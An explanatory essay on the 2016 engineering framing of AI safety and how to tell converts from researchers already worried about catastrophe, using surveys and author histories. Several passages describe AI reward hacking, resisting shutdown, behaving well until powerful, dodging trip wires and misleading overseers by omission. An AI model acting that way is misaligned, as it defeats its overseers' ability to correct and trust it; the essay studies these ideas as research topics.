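# Whether researchers who entered AI safety through near-term engineering problems came to worry about catastrophe

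## What was the engineering framing, and what could it have led to?

AI safety is research into how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm that their makers did not intend. The term covers both the fear that a future AI, more capable than any human, could drive humanity extinct and more ordinary concerns, such as whether a driverless car will recognise a pedestrian at dusk. For some years, nearly everyone who used the term had the first fear. In 2016, a group of researchers, some of them already worried about advanced AI, published a paper that hardly mentioned extinction. It described safety as a set of engineering problems in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer.

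Many researchers have worked on those problems since, and some may have come to fear a catastrophe. Others may have thought the work worth doing for ordinary reasons, or may never have connected it with catastrophe. Telling these groups apart takes some care because their papers can look the same.

### What "AI safety" meant before 2016

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) set out the argument behind the fear. It was written for the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The argument began with an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good put forward in 1965. A machine skilled enough at designing machines could improve itself repeatedly until it far exceeded human ability, possibly before anyone had safety measures ready. Such a machine could be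 dangerous without being hostile to people, because most goals are easier to achieve with more energy and raw material, and people need the same resources to live. The paper added that a dangerous system might behave well until it had enough power, since its makers would otherwise destroy it, in which case good behaviour in testing would be little evidence of safety.

This was roughly what insiders meant by "AI safety". The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses the phrase as an umbrella term for research on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a news item from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, refers to "AI scientists" and "AI safety researchers" as if they were separate professions. The safety researchers it names are the philosopher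 Nick Bostrom and two people from MIRI.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought worry about AI catastrophe to a wide public, and Elon Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat". *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017), a guide for teachers, noted that many people who built AI systems did not share this worry. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Other critics thought human-level AI was too far off to worry about, or thought the safety problem would be easier than the worriers supposed.

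In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, tried to bridge the gap with an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The letter never mentions extinction. It calls for research to make AI robust and beneficial: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI signed it. So did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who are among the best-known figures in deep learning (machine learning with large neural networks), and Oren Etzioni, a vocal critic of long-term worries about AI. The letter is so broad that we can infer almost nothing about what a signatory fears from the fact that they signed it.

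### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, went further than the letter and gave researchers something to do on Monday morning. The six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Their subject was accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real AI systems. They named five research problems and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

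- Avoiding negative side effects: the robot should not knock over a vase because the route through the vase is quicker.
- Avoiding reward hacking: a robot that earns points for seeing no mess should not switch off its camera.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should learn to tell a sweet wrapper from a lost phone without asking the staff about every object.
- Safe exploration: a robot that experiments with mopping should not try a wet mop on an electrical outlet.
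- Robustness to distributional shift: a robot that learned its trade in one building should notice when another building calls for different habits.

The paper sorts these problems by where the design goes wrong. Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective, the oversight problem comes from a correct objective that is impractical to check often, and the remaining two come from the learning process.

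Reward hacking is the easiest of these problems to follow. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually favours whatever raises that number. A designer who wants a clean office can't measure cleanliness directly, so they reward a robot when its camera detects no dirt. The robot can then score as well by covering its camera as by scrubbing the floor, and with less work. Training doesn't favour scrubbing, because the reward depends only on the camera reading. The same thing happens with any stand-in measure that is optimised hard enough. For example, a robot rewarded for using bleach, which normally goes with cleaning, may pour it down the drain.

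The paper also describes real cases. In one, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best, to try to produce a circuit that kept time. They got a radio that picked up the regular signals of a nearby computer. Game-playing programs had also already found and exploited bugs in their games. The paper's proposed remedies include capping the reward, combining several different measures, and planting "trip wires", which are deliberate loopholes that set off an alarm when the system uses them.

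All this is ordinary engineering, but a reader who knows the older argument can still find it there. Yudkowsky and colleagues had titled a section "Indifference, Not Malice", and Amodei and colleagues warn that an objective covering one task may "implicitly express indifference" over the rest of the environment. If humanity takes the place of the vase, the two arguments are nearly the same. In discussing reward hacking, Amodei and colleagues note that when a human hands out the reward, a system has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. In discussing trip wires, they concede that a sufficiently capable system might avoid them on purpose. A machine learning researcher in 2016 could have overlooked both remarks.

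Even the launch announcements described the problems differently. In *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), OpenAI called them "very practical" and said it had already added some to its public toolkit for testing reinforcement learning. A day later, in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) described the same five problems as long-term questions, "minor issues today" that would matter for future systems.

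Amodei and colleagues left out the extreme scenarios because they thought one could discuss accidents productively without them, and that including them led to imprecise speculation. In an August 2016 podcast for the Future of Life Institute (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*), Dario Amodei added that testable problems let a researcher try a fix, see which part fails, and try again.

### Three terms

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to fool a model. For example, a neural network might label photographs of rooms as clean or dirty. An attacker adds noise too faint for a person to notice to a photograph of a filthy room, and the network labels the room clean. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to give the right answer on such inputs. The subject later became a large research area, but the 2016 paper mentions it only briefly, as another way a system could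 game a reward that a neural network computes.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the data a model learned from, and it can occur without an attacker. For example, the cleaning robot has never encountered a pet, finds one in the office, and tries to wash it with soap. Some of the paper's authors had seen a similar problem while building speech recognisers. A system that learns from clean recordings predictably does badly on noisy ones, but it also often stays highly confident in its wrong transcriptions. OOD research therefore tries to get models to detect unfamiliar inputs as well as cope with them.

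Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room may break a vase in its path, which satisfies the reward but isn't what anyone wanted. The word had a more ambitious meaning at first. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) reserved "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a later research agenda, described alignment simply as "steering ML systems" and listed it alongside robustness, monitoring and the reduction of hazards in deployment. It opens with hospitals, roads and command centres, where a bad system could kill people without threatening the survival of the species.

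### What might happen to a recruit

A doctoral student who starts on one of the five problems in 2017 with no particular view about extinction could later respond in any of three ways, each of which would leave different evidence. She may come to hold catastrophic concern, the belief that advanced AI has a non-negligible chance of causing human extinction or a disaster of similar scale. That change is conversion. She may still think extinction far-fetched but believe that safety research deserves money and talent, including her own, which is support without conversion. Or she may treat her topic as a good technical puzzle with its own benchmarks and conferences and give no thought to its connection to catastrophe, which is indifference to catastrophe.

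| Outcome | In surveys | In papers | In careers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion | The same person reports no catastrophic concern on entry and some concern later | Topics shift towards failures that matter mainly in very capable systems; some papers give catastrophe as a reason for the work | Moves to groups that work on catastrophic risk, sometimes at a cost in pay or standing |
| Support without conversion | Wants more safety research, but puts the chance of extinction near zero | Cites safety agendas and justifies the work by failures in current systems | Stays in the same kind of job, takes safety grants, supervises safety students |
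| Indifference to catastrophe | Has no view on extinction, or has one that plays no part in the choice of work | Cites other technical papers, reports benchmark scores, rarely mentions the older safety literature | Follows the normal path in machine learning and changes topic when the field does |

The survey column is the most useful and the hardest to fill, because it requires surveying the same people at two dates. If a single survey shows that robustness researchers are more worried than their colleagues, they may have become worried after taking up the topic, but they could just as well have chosen it because they were already worried. Two surveys some years apart do not settle this if different people answered them, because the average can rise when worried people join or unworried people leave, even if nobody changes their mind.

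Headcounts and recruitment figures have the same weakness, because they don't show what people believed before they entered the field. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the number of people working full time to reduce risks from advanced AI at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, surveyed several hundred people in the field, and more than 60 per cent named a specific recruiting or training project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path.

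Papers are weak evidence of what their authors believe. Most work that might help against an existential risk also helps with some smaller and nearer problem, and an author who wants to get past reviewers will lead with the smaller one whatever she privately thinks. Citations are weak evidence too. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of society-wide risks from AI, lists the 2016 paper among technical approaches to existential risk from superintelligent machines. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses that paper's cleaning-robot examples to illustrate accidental failures. Both readings are fair, so a citation to the paper does not show which one the citing author had in mind.

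Career moves are stronger evidence of worry because people give something up to make them, though taking a well-paid safety job at an AI company is weaker evidence than taking a badly paid one at a non-profit. A researcher who took up robustness in 2017 and grew frightened in 2023 counts as a convert, since the change came after entry, but she might have grown just as frightened if she had spent those years on machine translation. The engineering framing contributed only if the work, or the people she met through it, helped to change her mind.

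People in the field have considered all three outcomes. In *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), the original poster says that existential risk is "definitely not necessary" to make the case for safety. One commenter likes the idea of recruiting people without that argument, mostly because they would be easier to persuade of the risk later. Another expects that a university given money for a professorship in AI safety would spend it on whatever its professors were already doing and mention safety in the press release. A single thread can't show how common these views were, but people evidently spoke openly about hoping to persuade recruits later.

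### Why support without conversion could count as success

Researchers who feared extinction could adopt the engineering framing without having to persuade others to share that fear. An experiment on reward hacking gives the same result whatever the experimenter believes about extinction, and a method that keeps a weak system from gaming its score may also work on a strong one. In the podcast that Conn published, Amodei said that an extremely powerful system with the problems in the paper would lead to some of Bostrom's scenarios, and he hoped that work on present systems would "start to shed light on the longer-term issues". He was content for a large part of the field to keep building better speech recognisers, provided that enough people worked on safety. MIRI moved some way in the same direction. In its machine learning agenda, by Taylor and others (2016), it set out eight research areas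 and noted that many already interested the wider machine learning community.

The first reactions fitted the plan. Etzioni told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions", and Amodei's explanation was that critics like Etzioni had objected mainly to vagueness, because they couldn't see how anyone would work on the problem. Etzioni could approve of the paper and keep his doubts about superintelligence. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and interviewed Amodei for the podcast, recalled the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that civil engineers talk about building bridges, not about building bridges that don't fall down. If AI researchers came to treat safety as an ordinary part of their work in the same way, people who never thought about extinction would do much of the safety work.

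The bet depends on the methods carrying over to far more capable systems and on somebody choosing the right problems, a choice that depends partly on what researchers believe. Yudkowsky and colleagues worried about a system that behaves well only until it is powerful. A researcher who feared extinction had a very good reason to study that problem, but one who cared only about cleaning robots had little, because the cleaning robot of 2016 could not behave that way. A participant in *The role of academia in AI Safety* objected that if the concrete problems are too watered down, solving them will not solve alignment, and recruits will come away thinking the task is easier than it is. Support from people who are not worried about catastrophe also produces little besides research. A lab that must decide whether to delay a product over a danger nobody has yet observed needs people who believe in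 the danger.

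## How can a convert be told from someone who was already worried?

A single survey can't show whether anyone changed their mind. Comparing two surveys can also mislead if different people answered each one. The average level of worry can then fall even though the group's members have grown more worried, or rise even though nobody's opinion has changed.

In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, 60 are worried about catastrophe. The subject becomes fashionable and 200 people join, 40 of them worried, so 100 of the 300 are now worried, or 33 per cent. Then 30 of the unworried change their minds and nobody becomes less worried, which raises the count to 130 of 300, or 43 per cent. Anyone who surveyed the field only at the beginning and the end would find a drop from 60 to 43 per cent and might well conclude, wrongly, that safety work reassures people.

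Suppose a field has 100 researchers, 50 of them concerned about catastrophe and 50 not. Forty of the unconcerned and 10 of the concerned then leave for other work. Of the 50 who stay, 40 are concerned. The concerned share has risen from 50 to 80 per cent, which looks like the result of persuasion even though nobody has changed their mind.

The general rule is short. Suppose a field starts with N people, C of them concerned. J people join, j of them concerned, and M people leave, m of them concerned. Let k be the number who become concerned minus the number who stop. The share at the end is then

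(C + j − m + k) / (N + J − M)

The value of k was 30 in the growing field and zero in the shrinking one. Two surveys measure only the share at the start and end, so k could be almost any number unless somebody also asked people what they believed when they joined and when they left. This matters a good deal for AI safety because the field has grown so fast that most of its members are newcomers, and their beliefs on arrival can affect the share more than any change of mind among the rest.

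Correlations within a single survey also can't reliably separate converts from people who were already worried. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reanalyses answers that the research group AI Impacts collected from machine learning researchers in the summer of 2022. Respondents who had thought more about "high-level machine intelligence" were more likely to put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5 per cent or higher. Thinking about the subject may frighten people, but frightened people also have more reason to think about it, and those who find the idea silly will stop early. Researchers with five years' experience or less worried more than their seniors, which could mean that a more anxious generation had arrived, that people calm down with age, or that anxious researchers leave the field.

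In 2023 the organisers of the Meta Coordination Forum, a gathering about the direction of effective altruism, sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts at places such as OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI. Nineteen replied, and all were concerned about catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Even this unanimous result doesn't show whether any of them were converts, because they may all have been concerned when they entered the field.

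### What better evidence would look like

The most direct evidence is dated statements by the same person from before and after she took up safety work. But few doctoral students publish their views on extinction, and those who do may publish only what is safe to say. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, raised the second problem with the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt in a January 2014 conversation, which MIRI (2014) published in paraphrase. Muehlhauser kept meeting AI scientists who thought that human-level AI would transform the world and could arrive within 50 years, but wrote as if making it safe would be fairly easy. He couldn't tell whether they believed this or wrote it to protect their funding and status. Steinhardt suggested that they might be underestimating the difficulty, as planners usually do, or might not want to think that their own work could do harm.

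Researchers who worried about catastrophe were under some pressure to keep quiet. In the summer of 2016 Conn watched all four White House symposia on AI and noticed how often researchers stood up to insist that the talks stick to short-term issues. A worried student in that audience who kept quiet then and spoke up in 2023 would have the same public record as a convert. Relying on dated statements therefore tends to overcount converts, and private evidence from the earlier period (letters, donations, whom the researcher chose to meet) is better evidence than published papers. Researchers may also overstate their worry, for example when applying for a safety grant.

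Researchers who said nothing about catastrophe may simply never have studied the question. Muehlhauser told Steinhardt that this was true of most of the AI researchers he tried to interest in it. One would say that human-level AI was 300 years away, but turn out to have read nothing about it and to be going on a hunch. Someone like that counts as unconcerned at entry, but if he later becomes worried, he is forming a first opinion, which is probably easier than giving up a considered one.

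Panel surveys, which ask the same people the same question every year, avoid the arithmetic problem above as long as people keep answering, but they usually don't. If those who lose interest in AI risk stop replying first, the panel has the same problem as a shrinking field. Anonymity should make people less likely to hide their views, but a panel of safety researchers alone can't separate the effect of their work from the effect of the news, so it needs a comparison group from another branch of machine learning. Small versions of such surveys exist. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys*, one organiser offered to share data on attitudes before and after two "Alignment Jams", which are short research hackathons. That design measures changes over a few days, among people who had already chosen to spend those days on alignment.

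Random assignment deals with selection directly. If an experimenter randomly assigns people to read either an argument about catastrophe or something else, the two groups start with about the same level of concern, and a later difference between them comes from the reading. The method suits a twenty-minute essay better than a five-year career, because nobody can randomly assign doctoral students to work on adversarial robustness. Participants may also say what they guess the experimenter hopes to hear, or the essay may make them more willing to admit a worry they already had.

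A training programme with more good applicants than places could better estimate its effect by choosing among them by lottery. At present the effects of such programmes are largely guesswork. According to 80,000 Hours, more than 7,000 people have taken courses from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full time in AI safety. In its guide, 80,000 Hours cautiously guesses that the courses made each of them about 10 per cent more likely to enter the field, which would mean that nearly 100 joined because of the courses and roughly 900 would have joined anyway.

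An easier approach is to choose the cohort before anyone knows the outcome. One could take every first author of a robustness paper at a particular conference in 2018 and look them all up eight years later. Starting with famous people who voiced alarm in 2023 and working backwards would turn up converts however rare they are. Choosing the cohort first avoids this problem, but it still requires some record of what these researchers believed in 2018. Those who left research or never spoke about the subject are also hard to classify, since counting them as unconcerned would be a guess.

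Most of the existing evidence is weaker than any of these because it rests on memory. *Your specific attitudes towards AI safety*, a call for survey responses on the forum LessWrong, covers both a person's first exposure to the subject and their level of concern. Its author defended the subjectivity of the answers as "a design feature". That is reasonable for learning how people understand their own histories, but a researcher who is frightened today may remember an old curiosity as fear, which would make converts look like people who had worried all along.

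### What the authors of *Concrete Problems* believed beforehand

Dated records from well before the 2016 paper exist for some of its six authors. On 27 October 2013, Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there, met MIRI's staff to argue about its strategy. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who later led the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), joined them. In its summary of the meeting, MIRI (2014) introduced the three visitors as members of the effective altruism community. Karnofsky opened by saying that he often talked with the other two about what MIRI was getting wrong.

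Amodei and Steinhardt disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky on a great deal. Yudkowsky described an AI that maximises smiling faces instead of human happiness and so covers the universe with them. Amodei and Steinhardt found this class of failure implausible. They thought it fairly plausible that someone could build an AI that only answers questions, and that examining its internal state would not be too hard. In the MIRI transcript, Amodei doubted that an AI would "necessarily be dangerous" just because it contained perceptual parts nobody fully understood. But when Yudkowsky said that an error in how a system modifies itself could twist its future purpose, Amodei replied, "Right, clearly." His doubts concerned how the danger would arise and what to do about it. The exchange doesn't reveal how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

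Amodei and Steinhardt also argued at the meeting for the approach later used in the 2016 paper. They said a plain English description was enough to hand a problem to academics, who know how to formalise things. Yudkowsky thought MIRI would have to get a problem 50 to 80 per cent solved before passing it on. *Concrete Problems* follows Amodei and Steinhardt's advice, using everyday examples such as an office robot and a vase. It also gives a good deal of space to reward hacking, a smaller-scale version of the smiling-faces problem. Either Amodei and Steinhardt had become more receptive to the idea by 2016, or they had only ever objected to the version involving the whole universe.

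Steinhardt was more explicit three months later, in the January 2014 conversation with Muehlhauser. He said he would motivate AI safety by pointing to bad outcomes from poorly engineered systems and to people's growing reliance on autonomous ones. Muehlhauser had already drafted something similar under the title "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but some people had objected that it would draw researchers into work of hardly any value. Steinhardt thought MIRI did not need to convince anyone of its more controversial claims. He said he rejected several of them himself and still thought the problem was "really important". He thought it was reasonable to expect that things would probably turn out fine, and also reasonable to expect the opposite. That view comes very close to catastrophic concern, and he held it while recommending the engineering framing. In 2015, still a doctoral student, he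 set out his opinions on AI risk in the essay *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, which includes a section headed "Long-term Goals, Near-term Research".

The 2013 transcript mentions a third author, who was not present. Karnofsky asks what "Paul" is doing, and Muehlhauser answers that he is developing the probabilistic metamathematics that came out of a MIRI workshop in November 2012. This is almost certainly Paul Christiano, who was therefore doing mathematics for MIRI's programme more than three years before *Concrete Problems* appeared.

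Chris Olah, John Schulman and Dan Mané are harder to classify. Open Philanthropy listed Steinhardt and Amodei as science advisors. Karnofsky welcomed the paper by Amodei and colleagues in June 2016 and wrote that four of its authors were "friends and technical advisors" of Open Philanthropy, which was then taking up risks from advanced AI as a cause. If Christiano was the third of the four, the fourth was Olah, Schulman or Mané. Advising a funder suggests interest in its causes, but it is much weaker evidence than a stated belief. When Olah announced the paper, he complained that earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative", which a worried person who wanted better arguments could have said as easily as a sceptic.

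"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the paper that did most to establish the engineering framing, had at least two authors who already took the long-term problem seriously, Steinhardt and Christiano, and very probably a third, Amodei. Their later statements about catastrophe therefore shouldn't count as evidence that engineering work converts people.

The same caution applies to Dan Hendrycks, who published on robustness and OOD detection before he led the writing of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* and helped to found the Center for AI Safety. By his later account, he resolved to work exceptionally hard after reading *The Limits of Morality*, by the philosopher Shelly Kagan, in high school. During Hendrycks's first year at university, Bastian Stern, who later worked at Open Philanthropy, suggested that he go into AI, and he chose it over quantitative trading. As a doctoral student at Berkeley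 he picked deep learning, although most of the safety community then worked on reinforcement learning. This account is recollection and includes no early estimate of the chance of extinction, so it is weaker evidence than Steinhardt's recorded conversation. But it places both his moral motive and the advice from someone close to effective altruism before the robustness papers. He seems much more likely to have been concerned before he chose engineering problems than to have become alarmed by working on them.

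### How safety researchers say they got in

The authors and Hendrycks are a few prominent people. Surveys of how people entered the field give a wider picture, and the most detailed ones come from Open Philanthropy.

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people, most of whom were doing or considering longtermist work, meaning work to improve the long-run future. In *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, Rose (2021) sorted them by the careers they seemed likely to pursue. Technical AI work was one of many categories, alongside AI policy and general research. About 39 per cent of the respondents had a doctorate or were studying for one. They were also much more engaged with effective altruism than respondents to the movement's general survey, as one would expect, since Open Philanthropy invited mainly people whom its staff or advisors already knew and thought promising.

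The survey's basic question, put in several forms, was "What was important in your journey towards longtermist priority work?" Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the influences that came out strongly across several measures were 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university effective altruism groups, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. OpenAI and LessWrong matched or beat them on some measures and did worse on others. On average, respondents first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at age 20. When they could also credit particular people they had talked to, they gave those people about 30 per cent of the credit, organisations about 40 per cent and written work about 15 per cent.

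Much of this follows from how the survey worked. All 34 influences it listed were in or near effective altruism, so a technical paper could be counted only if a respondent mentioned it unprompted in another answer. Rose also warned that the data mostly describe "success stories" and include very little about people who started on the path but left. Most of the influences had their effect between 2015 and 2018, which is at least the right period for the engineering framing.

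The 2023 survey handled the first of these problems better. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) reported answers from 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including AI company staff. In one section, they were asked to list, without prompting, the four most important influences on their current career path.

| Influence | Share naming it in their top four | People (of 329) |
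|---|---|---|
| A university group | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% | 38 |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% | 37 |
| Singer's writing | 4% | 14 |
| Bostrom's writing | 4% | 12 |
| MATS, a research training programme | 2% | 6 |

People could name several things, so the shares overlap and can't be added up. None of the 27 entries on the published list is a machine learning paper or a technical problem. This is the closest thing to direct evidence on whether the engineering framing brought people in, and it counts against the idea, at least for this group. But Bergal concedes that her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through the organisations whose influence it was measuring. A robustness researcher who had never met anyone in these circles was therefore unlikely to be invited. Bergal also concedes that people may have thought of projects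 the funder supported because the funder was asking.

Two other surveys reached different people, but the answers don't show what those people had believed before they became interested in AI safety. In early 2021 AI Safety Support, a small organisation that helped people into the field, ran an open survey asking what information they lacked, what would help them and why they weren't working on AI safety. One of its organisers estimated from the timing of the replies that half came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI risk. A survey connected with the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, with 61 respondents, asked about next steps, and the usual answer was a job, internship or fellowship. *Problems of people new to AI safety and my project ideas* reports interviews with 14 recent entrants. Several said that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had got them started, which was the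 only pattern the author found. Participants in training programmes often arrive with some history with the subject, as did most of the students on a summer programme run by the Center for AI Safety.

Contact with effective altruism or rationalist writing (the body of work around Yudkowsky and LessWrong) is not the same as prior concern. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that he found LessWrong at 14 through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. Years later he still considered AI safety "kind of weird and vague" and expected to go into finance. A call with 80,000 Hours and a year of safety internships changed his plans, and he says the internships gave him a much more visceral sense that something big was happening. His case is mixed, because he knew the arguments for years and took them more seriously once he was doing the work. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded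 the safety organisation Apollo Research, is a clearer case of prior concern. Someone handed him *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and he studied machine learning in order to work on safety. Bergal chose both accounts as illustrations and calls them cherry-picked.

Effective altruism and rationalist writing therefore brought in a large share of the pre-2023 entrants whom the field's main funder could find. Their share among all safety researchers is unknown, and it may be small among those who took up robustness through ordinary academic routes. Bergal thinks that newcomers now more often encounter AI safety without first passing through effective altruism. Her 2023 figures mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022.

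## Which arguments persuade machine learning researchers?

Most respondents to surveys about how safety researchers got started were already on their way into the field. Since 2022, several researchers have presented the case for worrying about AI catastrophe to machine learning researchers outside the field and recorded their reactions. These studies measured different things. How much people like an argument can't be used to judge whether it changes their beliefs, and a change of belief may not lead to a change of work. For example, a computer vision researcher may enjoy an essay about AI risk and rate it six out of seven without thinking catastrophe any more likely than before, while another may come to think it quite likely but continue with the same thesis.

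### Two arguments and 97 interviews

In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, and the other five on recommendation. About two thirds worked only in academia, and doctoral students were the largest group. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) explains that Gates presented some reasons for concern about advanced AI and then discussed them with the researchers.

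Gates first asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely described as a system able to do any current human job, including a chief executive's or a scientist's. The best available example of recent progress was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2020. Seventy-three of the 97 said at some point that AGI would arrive eventually. Of those, 32 per cent mentioned a date within 50 years and 40 per cent a date between 50 and 200 years away, though some gave more than one answer.

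Gates then put two arguments to the researchers. The alignment argument is that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. In Gates's example, an owner tells an AI chief executive to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects, but nobody knows how to write those wishes as a formula that a machine can optimise. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses a similar example, in which a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.

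The other argument concerns instrumental incentives. Even without a built-in survival instinct, a system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. Suppose the AI chief executive needs human approval for its plans, and the humans want a one-page memo. It can get more plans approved by leaving out whatever would make them object.

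Researchers were divided over both the alignment argument and the instrumental argument. Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 said both within the hour. A similar share, 55 of 91, called the instrumental argument valid at some point. The published analysis counts anyone who ever said "valid" as accepting an argument, which is a lenient standard. One person other than Gates sorted most of the answers into categories, and Gates corrected some of the results without checking them all.

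The objections are more informative than the totals. Against the alignment argument, researchers said that:

- the normal course of AI development would solve such problems;
- developers would test systems and catch faults before release;
- designers would not write an objective with such dangerous consequences;
- humans are badly aligned with one another too, which suggests a limit to how bad the problem can be;
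- alignment does not have to be perfect.

Researchers who objected to the instrumental argument mostly said that designers would choose a better loss function (the formula that scores a system during training) or that humans and other AI systems would monitor the system. Seventeen people thought deliberate misuse was the bigger problem, and 11 thought AGI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks.

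Someone who holds these objections can still be happy to work on reward design or monitoring. Such work may even reassure him, because it looks like problems being fixed in the normal course of development. Presenting safety as engineering gives him a reason to take part, but it doesn't answer his main reason for not worrying, which is that engineers usually fix problems.

Seventy-six per cent of the interviewees had heard of AI safety, but only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment. Thirty people who had never heard the term accepted the alignment argument, so one conversation was enough to get many researchers to agree, at least momentarily.

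Researchers already working near safety were among the most receptive to the alignment argument. Of 17 whose web pages or Google Scholar profiles listed robustness, privacy, fairness, interpretability or a related subject, 82 per cent called the argument valid at some point, compared with 43 per cent of 19 computer vision researchers. Both samples were small, and the safety group included some people who worked on long-term safety. The difference could also come from who chooses such work. Accepting the argument did not amount to alarm, since none of the few interviewees who described their own field as near-term safety expected AGI within 50 years.

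### What researchers like to read and hear

Later in 2022 Gates and Collin Burns ran a pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022), using eight written and recorded introductions to AI safety. About 28 randomly selected authors from NeurIPS, ICML and a third large conference, ICLR, went through the material and rated each introduction from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it. Everyone received the material in the same order, with its authors' names attached, and going through it all took about three and a half hours.

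| Preference | Author | Text or talk | Place in the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt | *More is Different for AI* (opening posts) | Second |
| 2 | Vael Gates | *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* | Sixth |
| 3 | Sam Bowman | *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | First, with Russell |
| 4 | John Schulman | *Frequent arguments about alignment* | Seventh |
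| 5 | Stuart Russell | *Of Myths and Moonshine* | First, with Bowman |
| 6 | Paul Christiano | *Current work in AI Alignment* | Fifth |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra | *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* | Fourth |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith | *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* | Third |

Technical pieces written by machine learning researchers for other machine learning researchers ranked highest. The two lowest-ranked pieces were the most direct about existential risk. In written comments, participants asked to hear from AI researchers, wanted empirical evidence, and disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear. *Concrete Problems* framed safety as engineering in 2016, and three of its co-authors, Steinhardt, Schulman and Christiano, were still fairly good at talking to engineers, although Christiano's talk ranked only sixth.

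The exact order of the ranking deserves little trust. When participants rated how much they liked each piece, Steinhardt averaged 5.7 and Gates 5.4, and a forum commenter calculated that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 29 per cent of the time. Gates also helped run the study, which may have led some participants to give Gates higher ratings. The bottom places are hard to interpret because Carlsmith's talk differed from Steinhardt's posts in subject, format, author's profession and place in the sequence. Its low score might reflect a dislike of the topic of extinction, of philosophers or of long videos. Another commenter suspected that seeing Carlsmith's talk first or last would change how people responded to everything else.

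The larger gap in the study is that nobody measured belief, which is different from agreement with a text. A reader can agree with every sentence of a mild text and be no more worried afterwards. One commenter noted that the better-liked pieces tended to be less ardent about existential risk, and suggested asking how much each one had changed people's views. The commenter added that gentle introductions might persuade more people but might also lead them to topics that matter less for existential safety. Another reader objected that the whole exercise presupposed that the arguments were right and only their presentation needed work.

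Marius Hobbhahn, who had gone into machine learning to work on safety, came to similar conclusions about how to present the arguments. During his master's degree and doctorate in Tübingen, he had between 100 and 200 conversations about AI safety with academics, mostly doctoral students. Some took place at a poster that introduced the subject and invited questions. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022), he reported that people took him less seriously when he began with existential risk. He found this understandable. He had been sceptical himself when someone told him that fertiliser overuse would end civilisation, mostly because he couldn't picture how it would lead to extinction.

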